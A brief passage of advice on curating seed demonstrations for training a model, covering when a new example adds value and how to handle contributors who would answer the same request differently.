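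Another paraphrase by the same author is probably the least useful addition to a set of a dozen demonstrations, unless the seeds all share a phrase that the model might copy. A request that the existing seeds don't show how to answer, such as the one about the novel, is likely to add more. If two contributors would answer it differently, the developer has to choose between them or state in the seed when each answer applies. Including both answers without explanation would leave the model to resolve the contradiction in its own way.
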